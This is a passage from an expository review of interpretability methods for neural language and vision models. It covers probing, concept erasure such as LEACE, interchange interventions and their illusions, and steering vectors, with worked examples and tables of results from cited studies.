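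A neural probe that passes its controls is good evidence that information is present, but only weak evidence about how the model stores it. Often the choice between a linear and a non-linear probe makes little difference. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) chose linear probes because a non-linear probe might solve the task itself. It also tested non-linear probes, which were more accurate but gave the same ranking of models and the same rise and fall in accuracy across layers.

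### Consequences for the linear representation hypothesis

The strong version of the hypothesis, that all or nearly all features are single directions, fails if a circle or a spiral counts as one feature. A defender could instead count the days of the week as seven features whose directions happen to lie in one plane, and the finding of seven separate states makes that more plausible. This defence is harder to make for numbers, because Kantamneni and Tegmark found that numbers left out of the fit were also in their expected positions on the spiral.

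Engels and colleagues question whether every feature is one-dimensional, but they still treat an activation as a sum of features, each in its own low-dimensional flat subspace. A linear map to two coordinates recovers the circle formed by the days of the week, so linear methods still work if the investigator looks for a plane instead of a line.

None of these cases contradicts the weak version of the claim, that some features are directions. The Othello case even supports it, because an apparent counterexample became one of its best-supported examples once the labels changed.

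## Testing whether the model uses the separated concept

A probe, linear or not, can succeed on new data even if the model doesn't use the information the probe recovers. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how probing studies between 2016 and 2019 found many kinds of information in activations, and they urge care in drawing conclusions from these findings. Testing whether the model uses the information requires intervening on the activations.

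### Decodability, effect and mechanism

Suppose a probe recovers people's birth years from a language model's activations at their names. This could support three claims of increasing strength.

- Birth year is decodable at this layer. A probe that passes the controls described earlier is enough to show this.
- The direction affects the output. Changing an activation along the direction must change the year the model gives, in the predicted way, and by more than equal changes along other directions do.
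- The model works out the birth year, stores it along this direction and reads it from there when it answers. This is a claim about mechanism, and it needs evidence about the parts of the model that write the value and the parts that read it.

Even a direction that changes the output when someone pushes on it may play no part in the model's ordinary runs.

### Erasing the concept

One way to test whether a model uses a concept is to remove the concept from the activations and see what the model can no longer do. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing*.

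1. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the property from the activations.
2. Project the activations so that they lose the directions this classifier relied on.
3. Fit a new classifier to what remains, and repeat until it scores within one percentage point of always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered activations through the rest of the model and measure its performance.
5. Do the same after removing an equal number of random directions.

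Removing one direction is usually not enough to prevent a linear classifier from predicting the concept. In the earlier two-coordinate example comparing fitting methods, a linear classifier still reaches 68% accuracy after the LDA direction is removed, because the class means also differ along the remaining dimension.

Elazar and colleagues tested BERT, a language model that predicts words from the context on both sides. They altered its final-layer activations and measured how often it still predicted the right word. Before the change, accuracy was about 94%.

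| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
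| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are easy to decode, but removing them did not hurt BERT's predictions. Part of speech clearly mattered, since removing it did far more damage than removing random directions. The result for grammatical relations is much weaker than it looks, because removing them meant removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing any 738 would ruin its predictions.

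The table covers words that BERT could see. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, removing phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. So the model may use phrase boundaries slightly when the word is hidden. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may use them too.

Removing hundreds of directions also destroys much information unrelated to the property. *LEACE* (2023) gives a method that removes as little as possible. It relies on a theorem that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if all classes have the same mean activation. The "if" direction follows from convexity, because the average loss over a class is at least the loss at that class's mean score. If the classes share a mean activation, they also share a mean score, so guessing that score every time does at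 least as well as the predictor.

For a concept that is either present or absent, the LEACE formula works out to

h′ = h − Δ × [w·(h − μ)] / (w·Δ), with w = Σ⁻¹Δ,

where μ is the mean of all activations, Σ is their covariance matrix (assumed invertible) and Δ is the difference between the class means. The method thus measures the concept along the LDA direction and subtracts it along the mean-difference direction. Afterwards both classes have mean μ. This point lies in both convex hulls, so no hyperplane can separate them.

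*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out, however, that a linear score can still rank the classes better than chance when their means are equal. Suppose three "present" examples score 1 and a fourth scores −3, while every "absent" example scores 0. Both means are 0, but the AUROC is 0.75. LEACE also does not prevent later layers from recovering the concept through non-linear functions.

The choice of erasure method can change the conclusion about where a concept matters most. LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase 18 part-of-speech tags from a single layer of BERT, while the repeated projections removed 360 and still left the tags partly decodable. Part of speech appeared to matter most at layer 6 when it was erased with the projections. With LEACE, the effect was mild up to layer 8 and largest at layer 11.

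LEACE removes so little that it can be applied at every layer in turn. It is refitted at each layer because the earlier edits change the later activations. In LLaMA-7B, erasing part of speech this way raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions left it at 0.69, so the model depends heavily on this information. An older, less precise erasure method raised the loss to 3.24, so using it would have greatly overstated the dependence.

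### Swapping a coordinate between two inputs

Instead of deleting a concept, an investigator can replace its value with the value from another input. If v is a unit vector, h_base is the activation being changed and h_source comes from the other input, the swap is

h_new = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)v.

This swap replaces the base activation's coordinate along v with the source's and leaves everything orthogonal to v unchanged. Suppose the base prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the source prompt is "The Colosseum is in". If v encodes the city, the model should now complete the base prompt with "Rome". Swapping the whole activation, as Marks and Tegmark did to choose a token position, tests everything at that location, so it can't single out a direction.

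Researchers often score such swaps by interchange intervention accuracy. They specify a simple algorithm that the model might be following, work out what the algorithm would output after each swap, and count how often the model's output matches.

Distributed alignment search uses the effect of the swap to find v. It starts from a random direction, performs swaps on many pairs of inputs, and compares each output with the one the algorithm predicts. Gradient descent then adjusts v to reduce the mismatch, while the model's weights stay fixed. For concepts that need several dimensions, *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes training a rotation of the whole activation space and swapping some of the rotated coordinates.

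The search selects a direction for its effect on the training pairs, so the direction needs testing on new pairs. Restricting the search to rotations also matters, because Sutter and colleagues proved that a perfect match found with unrestricted invertible maps is uninformative on its own.

### Accurate probes that point in unused directions

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) used this search to check what regression probes find, comparing probes with and without a ridge penalty. Regression probes predict a number instead of separating two classes.

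Their explanation starts with the principal components of the activations. Coordinates along different components are uncorrelated over the dataset, so each component's weight can be worked out separately. Let z_j be the coordinate of example j along one component and f_j the target, both shifted to have mean zero. The weight w minimises

Σ(wz_j − f_j)² + λw².

Setting the derivative to zero gives w(Σz_j² + λ) = Σz_jf_j. Dividing both sides by the number of examples, n, gives

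w = cov / (variance + λ/n),

where cov is the covariance between the coordinate and the target, and the variance is that of the coordinate.

A component that is unrelated to the target still has a nonzero covariance with it in a finite sample, typically about σ_vσ_f/√n, where σ_v and σ_f are the standard deviations of the component and the target. Without a penalty, the component's weight is this covariance divided by σ_v², or about σ_f/(σ_v√n), which grows without limit as σ_v shrinks. The components with the least variance can therefore get the largest weights. With a penalty, the divisor is at least λ/n, so the weight shrinks towards zero as σ_v does.

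Here is an illustration with made-up components, 8,000 examples and a target with variance 1.

| Component | Variance | Covariance with target | Weight, no penalty | Weight, λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 4 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Unrelated and quiet | 0.0001 | 0.00011 | 1.12 | 0.00009 |

Without a penalty, the meaningless component gets more than seven times the weight of the informative one. The penalty reduces that ratio to less than one thousandth. Haufe and colleagues had warned that a classifier can give a large weight to a channel with no signal, but they could not intervene on a brain to test such a weight.

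Emneby and colleagues tested the prediction on Llama-2-7B, using the names of 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999. Each prompt was a name followed by "was born in 19", so the next digit gives the decade. They fitted probes for the true birth year to the layer-8 activations at the end of the name. They then swapped coordinates between pairs of people and computed the model's average predicted decade, on a scale from 0 to 9. The intervention loss is the mean squared difference between this prediction and the source person's decade.

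| Direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to the search's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe without penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Ridge probe, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

The probe without a penalty fitted the birth years best, but swapping along its direction gave an intervention loss of 13.7, the same as no intervention. The ridge probe and the search roughly halved the loss. The typical error fell from 3.7 decades to about 2.7 for the ridge probe and 2.5 for the search, so even the best direction gave only partial control.

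Part of the reason is that people hardly differ along the unpenalised direction, so a swap barely changes the activation. Emneby and colleagues also ran the search within the 100 components with the largest weights and found no effective direction. They showed that the ridge probe does not simply favour high-variance directions, since it gave little weight to the top component, whose variance was about 6,700 times that of the ridge direction.

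Ordinary held-out data would have exposed the bad probe for Llama. On an 80/20 split, the unpenalised probe's loss rose from 0.05 in training to 0.38 on new names, while the ridge probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. The other testbed was a small transformer trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states, where the probe's target was the probability of each state. There the unpenalised probe beat the ridge probe even on held-out sequences, but still had almost no effect on the output. When fitted to every possible sequence of up to eight tokens, it put 91.5% of its squared weight on a single direction whose variance was about 10⁻¹⁸, small enough to be rounding error. Sampling noise can't explain that result, because nothing was sampled, and Emneby and colleagues leave the cause open.

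The recommendation is therefore to try several penalties and keep the one whose direction has the most faithful effect. The evidence comes from only one large model and one small one, and the main Llama comparison used the same data to fit the probes, choose the penalty and measure the result. It is less certain how far the recommendation applies to separating hyperplanes. The formula does cover LDA, because regressing labels of +1 and −1 on activations gives the LDA direction. But the experiments included no classifiers, and logistic regression has no such simple formula.

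### Which parts of a truth direction affect the answer

A direction can also mix parts that affect the output with parts that affect only the probe. Tiwari and colleagues found this in the truth probe they split into SAE features. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer incorrectly, then asked it whether factual statements were true or false. Removing the whole probe direction at layer 20 changed 18.1% of its answers, so the direction affects the output.

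They then removed smaller groups of features. Some features were both well aligned with the probe and influential on the answer, as estimated from small changes. Removing 16 of these flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing equally large groups that were aligned only with the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's score about five times as much as removing the features that met both criteria. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips were not a sign of general breakdown.

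The shared features had an advantage because they were selected partly for their influence on the answer. This doesn't explain the whole result, since the 16 features with the highest estimated influence flipped only 5.4% of answers. The gap was narrower when the features were ranked on one half of the statements and tested on the other (12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones). The probe-only features therefore had some effect on the answers too.

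It is also unclear whether the shared features represent truth. In a test on 800 statements, the model answered "True" to 710. Removing 16 shared features changed 86 of these answers to "False", but only 4 of the other 90 to "True". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Removing features that merely made the model more likely to answer "True" would produce much the same pattern.

### Tokens that matter before they are readable

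Activations can also strongly affect the model's output when the concept is hard to decode from them. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes in an image. The model splits the image into patches, each with its own token, and adds a CLS token that it uses to make its prediction.

One experiment used an image with two objects and a copy with one object erased. Copying the remaining object's middle-layer activation from the two-object run into the one-object run changed the model's count from 1 to 2, even though that object looks identical in both images. Linear probes recovered the total count only weakly from these middle-layer object tokens. In the final layers, probes on object tokens were over 90% accurate, but swapping the tokens' activations no longer changed the count.

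| Token | Layers | Count decodable | Swap changes the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Middle | Weakly | Yes |
| Object | Final | Over 90% | No |
| CLS | Middle | Over 90% | No |
| CLS | Final | Over 90% | Yes |

Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention is still moving information from the object tokens to the CLS token in the middle layers. Once that transfer has finished, the count is still readable in the object tokens but no longer moves to the CLS token. Swapping the CLS token in the middle layers has no lasting effect because later layers keep writing to it. A swap with no effect therefore shows only that this copy at this layer does not determine the output, and the model may still use the information elsewhere.

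The swaps replaced whole tokens rather than just the coordinates along a probe direction, so they may have moved information that no linear probe for the total count would detect. Further tests suggest that the middle-layer tokens hold only a rough count. Moving one object's token from a three-object image into a one-object image raised the count to 2, never to 3.

### Chameleon and BAGEL

The same test can also give opposite results in two models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, studied models trained on both text and images. For each model, they computed the mean difference between text and image representations, then removed this direction while the model worked on text-only tasks. In one task, "navigate", the model must determine whether a list of moves leads back to the starting point. In a control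 task, it must evaluate a logical expression.

In Chameleon-7B, the projection onto this direction at layer 5 distinguished navigate prompts from logic prompts with 100% accuracy. Removing the direction at that layer lowered accuracy on navigate by 27.6 points and raised it on logic by 5.6. BAGEL has separate routes for understanding and generating images, each with its own direction. The understanding direction distinguished the two kinds of prompt with 73% accuracy at layer 27, clearly better than random directions, but removing it harmed the spatial task no more than the control. Removing the generation direction harmed the spatial task by 16.8 points more than the control.

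The readable direction affected spatial answers in Chameleon but had no selective effect in BAGEL's understanding route. When Zhang and colleagues removed random components of the same size from Chameleon's early layers, they saw no comparable gap between the tasks, so random directions don't explain the Chameleon result.

The comparison is weaker because the probe only had to recognise which task a prompt came from, which is easy from the vocabulary. In another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, random directions gave 82.5% accuracy on average, while the direction with a strong effect gave only 54%. Accuracy at recognising the task is weak evidence about whether spatial information can be decoded along the direction.

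Chameleon's accuracy is also a concern. Navigate has two possible answers, so guessing would give about 50%, but the model scored 42% before the removal and about 14% after it. A score that far below guessing suggests that the removal may have affected the model's ability to give a usable answer, not only its ability to keep track of a position. Adding the direction back at the next layer recovered 8.0 points, but random directions recovered 6.8 on average, so the recovery is not evidence for this particular direction.

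### Incomplete and unselective interventions

Every test so far assumes that the intervention changed the concept and nothing else. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) used separately trained probes on the altered activations to measure how well this assumption holds. They scored interventions from 0 to 1 on completeness, which is how close a probe's reading of the concept comes to the intended value, and selectivity, which is how little a probe's reading of another property changes. The harmonic mean of the two is the reliability score.

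The test case was grammatical number in BERT. In "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", the verb must agree with "boy", so an intervention should change the number of "boy" and leave the number of "keys" alone. These are the results for the final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

| Intervention | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push across the linear boundaries (AlterRep) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
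| Non-linear push guided by an MLP probe (FGSM) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Erasure by repeated projection (INLP) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Erasure of a small subspace (RLACE) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Elazar and colleagues used INLP, and AlterRep uses the same classifiers. Pushing activations across the classifiers' boundaries was far more complete than deleting the directions. Canby and colleagues suggest this is because an activation that encodes "boys" instead of "boy" corresponds to a real sentence, whereas no English sentence has a subject without number.

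This also makes the low scores for erasure hard to interpret. The inspecting probes were not trained on such activations, and a probe can make a high-confidence prediction on an unfamiliar activation even if the information is gone. The scores are good evidence that erasure produces unusual activations, but weaker evidence that it fails to remove the concept.

Non-linear pushes were the most reliable method in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. So if a linear intervention in an early layer has no effect, it may have failed to change the concept.

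### Dormant pathways

A swap can produce exactly the predicted output and still be misleading. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this using a direction that combines two unrelated parts. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first differs between inputs, but no later part of the model uses it. Changing the second would change the output, but it is 0 for every input.

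Let the source activation be (1, 0) and the base activation be (−1, 0). Swapping either coordinate alone leaves the output unchanged, because the first coordinate doesn't affect the output and the second is 0 in both activations. Now consider a swap along v = (1, 1)/√2. The source's coordinate along v exceeds the base's by √2, so the swap adds √2 × v = (1, 1) to the base, giving (0, 1). The second coordinate is now 1, which activates a pathway that was dormant in both runs. The output therefore changes as if the model had used v to read the concept, although it hadn't in either run.

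The hidden layers of MLPs are especially prone to this because they are much wider than the residual stream they write to, so the output matrix maps many directions to zero. Makelov and colleagues found such a case in GPT-2. In one example prompt, Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands some milk to someone, and the model should predict "Mary". They found a direction in an MLP that seemed to encode which name came first, although earlier work had found that this MLP contributed almost nothing to the task. To check the result, they split the direction into the part that the output matrix maps to zero and the remainder, then swapped activations along the remainder alone. If the effect largely disappears, the original result depended on the part that is mapped to zero.

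In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that don't affect the next matrix's output, so a genuine representation can have a component in those directions too. Their evidence on the GPT-2 case is strong. In MLP layers, the search's interchange intervention accuracy was at most 4.2%, although GPT-2 solves 91.6% of these problems, and Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had relied on an average shift in the scores of the two names, which can be sizeable even if the answer rarely changes.

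Wu and colleagues' mathematical counterexample is less convincing. A toy network has hidden units (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is x. Both sides agree that the third unit genuinely carries x. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping the third unit gives an output of 5. Wu and colleagues then swap along only the part of this direction that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and get 1.8, so the third unit seems to fail the check even though it carries x. But a coordinate swap requires a unit vector, and this vector's length is only about 0.45. When it is rescaled to length 1, the swap also gives 5, so the third unit passes the check.

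The dispute is partly about which claim a swap supports. A swap along (1, 1)/√2 changes the output, so the direction has an effect. This does not show that the model uses the direction in ordinary runs, where the second coordinate never changes.

Emneby and colleagues argue that their birth-year swaps limit the risk because the copied values occur naturally, but this protects only partly, since a naturally occurring value can still create a combined activation that no input produces, such as (0, 1) in the example above. Their choice to intervene on the residual stream is a better reason for confidence, because Makelov and colleagues expect the problem to be less common there.

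### Evidence for a mechanism

Makelov and colleagues also give an example of stronger evidence. In the same GPT-2 task, they found a residual-stream direction for which name came first. Earlier research had identified the attention heads involved, so the researchers could check the direction against what those heads were known to do, as well as against the model's final answer.

For Llama's birth years, a comparable account would identify the attention heads and MLPs that write the year along the direction as the model processes a name, and the later components that read it when the model outputs a digit. Blocking the route between them should remove the effect of a swap. Changing the year at its source should shift the coordinate by a predictable amount, and then shift the answer to match. Emneby and colleagues did not look for these components. Zhang and colleagues report the same limit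 in their study, which tests whether a direction is necessary but not which circuits write and read it.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that researchers usually propose a few candidate algorithms by hand, out of a vast number of possible ones, and then estimate interchange intervention accuracy from a random sample of inputs. A high score for one algorithm therefore doesn't rule out another that predicts the same outputs on those inputs. To tell the two apart, researchers need inputs or swaps for which the algorithms predict different answers.

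## Steering a model by moving activations across the boundary

Erasure and swaps are mainly research tools. Steering is a simpler intervention with a practical aim, which is to change how a model behaves without retraining it or lengthening its prompt. It adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the activation during a run:

h′ = h + αv.

The steering vector v sets the direction in which the activations move, and the number α sets how far. Researchers have used steering to shift traits such as honesty, sycophancy, sentiment and refusal.

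### The step that reaches the boundary

Adding αv changes a probe's score from w·h + b to w·h + b + α(w·v). Setting the new score to zero gives the step that just reaches the boundary:

α = −(w·h + b) / (w·v).

If w·v is zero, v is parallel to the boundary, and adding any multiple of it leaves the score unchanged. For any other v, adding some multiple of it moves the activation to the boundary, even if v has almost nothing to do with the concept. The shortest path to the boundary is along w.

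In the earlier two-coordinate example, the class averages are (−1, 0) for "absent" and (1, 0) for "present", and the LDA boundary is x − 0.8y = 0. An activation at (−1, 0) scores −1, and there are two natural ways to bring the score to zero.

| Direction of the step | Length of the step | End point | Change in y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference: (1, 0) | 1.00 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Probe: (1, −0.8) | 0.78 | (−0.39, −0.49) | −0.49 |

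The probe step is shorter, but it also shifts y, which has nothing to do with the class, by −0.49. If later layers use y for something else, such as how formal the text is, the step changes that too.

The probe step is shorter than the mean-difference step in Euclidean distance but longer in Mahalanobis distance, √(s·Σ⁻¹s), where Σ is the within-class covariance. This measure counts a step s as longer if activations within a class rarely vary in that direction. By this measure, the mean-difference step has length 1.67 and the probe step 1.74, and no step to an LDA boundary is shorter than the one along the mean difference. This is an argument for steering along the mean difference even when another direction classifies better.

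The formula gives a different α for each activation, but researchers usually apply one α to every input. If v is the full mean difference, (2, 0), then α = 0.5 moves the average "absent" activation onto the boundary, so half of the class crosses it. With α = 1, the "absent" class moves onto the "present" class, and about 95% of its activations cross the boundary.

### Choosing the vector and measuring its effect

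Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used a common method called contrastive activation addition. Each training example is a question with two answers, only one of which shows the target behaviour. For instance, a question about impatience offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. The model processes the question twice, once with each answer's letter appended, and v is the difference between the two activations at that letter, averaged over the training examples. Tan and colleagues randomised which letter went with the target behaviour so that v would not simply encode the difference between "A" and "B".

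They tried every layer on validation data. The best layer was similar for many behaviours, so they fixed it at layer 13 of 32 in Llama-2-7B-Chat and layer 21 in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. They added the vector at the last token of the prompt, with seven values of α from −1.5 to 1.5. For longer outputs, researchers often add it at every generated token.

Both measures of success use the model's score for the target answer minus its score for the other answer. The first, "steerability", is the slope of a straight line fitted to the average of this difference as α increases. A slope of 2 means that each unit of α multiplies the odds of the target answer by e² ≈ 7.4. The second is the share of inputs for which steering lowers the difference, pushing the model away from the target answer.

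Neither measure detects damage to the model's other abilities. To test for it, Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, ran the steered model on 50 unrelated prompts and computed the KL divergence, Σ p log(p/q), between its next-token probabilities with and without steering. The divergence is zero if steering changes none of these probabilities. Dividing the gain in the target token's probability by the divergence gives the benefit per unit of side effect. Other researchers check whether scores on standard benchmarks fall. Damage usually grows with α, and very large values make the text less fluent. Steering only when a score passes a threshold can limit the harm, because the model runs unsteered on all other inputs.

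### Why the verdict can flip while behaviour does not

Crossing the boundary flips the probe's verdict by construction. The output changes only if later layers read something that the step has altered.

Suppose that the later layers in the two-coordinate example use only the value 0.8x + y. This is a crude measure of the concept, with a d′ of only 0.94, but a network does not necessarily use the best one. The probe step changes x by 0.61 and y by −0.49, so the value changes by 0.8 × 0.61 − 0.49 = 0. Doubling the step moves the activation well onto the "present" side, but the output stays the same. The mean-difference step, by contrast, raises the value by 0.8.

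Billa found a gap of this kind in Gemma-2-2B. A logistic regression probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, but adding the mean difference in early layers had no effect on the probability of the target answer. Billa argues that steering works where the concept already lines up with the model's output layer. To measure this alignment, Billa applied the output layer directly to activations from earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens, and counted how often the top-scoring token was the right answer. Across 24 two-way concepts, the highest logit lens accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation with the largest steering effect of 0.86 to 0.91, depending on the model.

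In one demonstration, Billa tried to make Gemma answer "Paris" where the right answer was London. The vector had no effect at layer 13, the middle of the network. At layer 22, the model completed "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

The correlation is partly due to concepts that the output layer cannot read and for which steering has no effect. Without them, the correlation was about 0.5 in two models and 0.84 to 0.93 in three others. One exception was grammatical gender, for which the output layer was right half the time but steering raised the probability of "she" by only 0.012. Billa suggests that the probability had little room to rise because it was already about 0.4, but this is not convincing, since it could still have risen by 0.6.

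Alignment with the output layer can't be a general requirement either. Billa found that it usually appears only in the last quarter of the network, but Tan and colleagues got their best results in Llama at layer 13 of 32. A vector added that early can presumably still work by changing what later layers compute, even if the output layer could not use it directly. Billa's tasks were mostly factual completions with one-token answers, and the measure may be better suited to those than to traits like sycophancy.

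### Why some behaviours steer and others do not

Early work on steering mostly reported average effects. Tan and colleagues looked at individual inputs across 40 datasets and found that, in several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs. The answer format explained some of this variation. In one dataset the vector worked better when the target answer was "B", and in another when it was "A", although the training data was balanced. The vectors also worked less well, on average, when the prompt contained an instruction for or against the behaviour. Behaviours that were easy to steer in Llama tended to be easy to steer in Qwen too, which suggests that steerability depends more on the behaviour or its dataset than on the model.

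Joschka Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (dated June 2025, posted February 2026), looks for that cause in the activations. It covers 36 of these behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, with 250 training pairs and 500 test prompts for each. The two possible predictors are d′ along the mean-difference line and agreement, which is the average cosine between v and the difference within each training pair.

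Both predicted steering success. A workshop paper on the same experiments, by Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives these rank correlations for agreement:

| Agreement compared with | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Average steering effect | 0.76 |
| Share of inputs pushed the wrong way | −0.78 |
| d′ along the mean-difference line | 0.71 |

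When d′ was higher, steering also had larger effects and pushed fewer inputs the wrong way. Average agreement was 0.48 for the six most steerable behaviours and 0.19 for the six least steerable. Steering pushed about 18% of inputs the wrong way in the first group and 48% in the second.

Part of the correlation with effect size may arise because v is shorter when the differences agree less. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel in the average. If they all have length L and their average cosine with v is c, then v has length cL. So v would be about half as long as a typical difference for the most steerable behaviours and a fifth as long for the least steerable, which roughly matches the lengths in Braun's thesis. A shorter vector moves activations less at the same α, but it does not move them in the opposite direction, so the correlation with wrong-way inputs is better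 evidence that agreement matters.

The thesis also projected activations onto LDA and logistic regression directions. The LDA direction completely separated the activations even for the example of a hard-to-steer behaviour, which was to be expected because it had been fitted to those same 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions. The d′ values along the LDA and mean-difference directions were not significantly correlated across behaviours. Separability along some direction is therefore a poor guide to steering, and predictions of steerability should use separation along the vector that will be added.

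Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the test to six models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of v divided by the total variance within the two classes. Its correlation with steerability ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 in individual models. Over all models it was 0.76, or 0.74 after controlling for either the dataset or the layer. Manifold capacity, the measure based on random projections, was a weaker predictor in every model. The concern about vector length applies here too, since the ratio's numerator is the squared length of v.

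To investigate what the ratio measures, they generated artificial activations as sums of one known concept direction and a random selection of others. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between v and the true direction, and almost no correlation with how much the directions overlapped. So separation may predict steering because it indicates how accurately the mean difference recovers the concept's direction. The artificial data included no model to steer, so the link between an accurate direction and successful steering remains a hypothesis.

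### An experiment that would test the cause

All these results are correlations across datasets and layers, as Braun, Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge. Something else, such as how coherently the model represents the behaviour, could cause both good separation and good steering.

A direct test would change the separation and as little else as possible. Researchers could fine-tune copies of one model with an extra training term that raises or lowers d′ for a single behaviour at a single layer. They would check that the copies still give similar answers without steering, then steer each copy with vectors of equal length. If separation matters, steering should push fewer inputs the wrong way in the copies with higher d′. Another copy trained to separate an unrelated concept would show how much fine-tuning alone changes the result.

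Braun thinks experiments that shape representations are infeasible for now, because nobody can identify a model's true representation of a behaviour. But this test needs control only over d′. Even if raising d′ left steering unchanged, the result would show that separation can increase without making the behaviour easier to control.

One result counts against the simple explanation that closer agreement between activation differences makes steering more reliable. Braun and colleagues compared seven kinds of training prompt, some of which included instructions or worked examples encouraging or discouraging the behaviour. These additions made the differences agree more closely from pair to pair, but steering was not much more reliable. Across the seven kinds, steering pushed between 29% and 43% of inputs the wrong way, compared with 33% for the plain prompts. The added text may create agreement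 that has little to do with the behaviour.

### Prompting as an alternative, and limiting side effects

The 2024 review *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* criticised researchers for mostly testing each steering method on datasets made for that method, often without common benchmarks. On AxBench, a benchmark published in 2025, asking for the behaviour in the prompt worked better than every steering method tested. Steering is therefore hard to justify as the default way to control a model, though it may still be useful where prompts are easy to override.

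Side effects are a further disadvantage, and one recent method reduces them by working out which part of the vector causes them. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied steering inside attention heads. A head computes a query vector q for the current token and a key vector k for each token it can attend to, and tokens with a larger q·k get more attention. Adding αr to the query changes the score of token j by α(r·kⱼ), leaving out a constant scale factor. Attention depends only on differences between scores, so what matters for two tokens a and b is

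α r·(k_a − k_b).

On ordinary tasks with contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of the attention. Luo and colleagues found that steering often moved attention from these "focus" tokens to the rest, and more so as α increased. Steering a query works only by changing attention, so preventing every change in attention would also prevent the steering. Removing the directions that accounted for just 20% of the variation among keys eliminated most of the steering effect.

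Their method, SKOP, removes only the parts of r that move attention between the two groups. Suppose the focus tokens have keys (2, 1) and (2, −1), the other tokens have keys (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the query is (1, 0). The focus tokens then receive 88% of the attention. Adding r = (−1, 1) to the query reduces this to 50%. The groups' average keys differ only in the first coordinate, so SKOP would remove that coordinate from r and add (0, 1) to the query. The focus tokens then keep their 88%, while attention within each group still shifts towards the token whose key has a second coordinate of 1.

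SKOP estimates these directions from sample tasks and corrects only the heads most prone to the problem. It reduced the loss on unrelated tasks by a factor of five to seven and kept over 95% of the steering effect. The derivation doesn't apply to the more common practice of steering the residual stream, where the added vector changes queries, keys and MLP outputs at once.

### From steering to mechanism

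Successful steering, like a successful swap, shows that a direction can influence the output but not that the model uses it in ordinary runs.

The output formula gives an extreme case. At the final layer, adding α(u(king) − u(queen)) to the activation raises the log-odds of "king" over "queen" by

α‖u(king) − u(queen)‖²,

whatever the context. This works even in an untrained model, which has learned nothing about gender. Steering close to the output can therefore succeed simply because the vector points at the right tokens.

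Very different vectors can also steer the same behaviour. Braun and colleagues made steering vectors from seven kinds of prompt. The average cosine between vectors from different kinds ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet all seven kinds raised the target answer's score on average. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.07 are almost perpendicular, but they could both work through one shared direction. If each had a cosine of about 0.26 with that direction and their remaining components were perpendicular to each other, the cosine between the two vectors would be 0.26² ≈ 0.07. They could also work through separate pathways. The steering results fit both explanations, so they don't identify the direction that the model uses.

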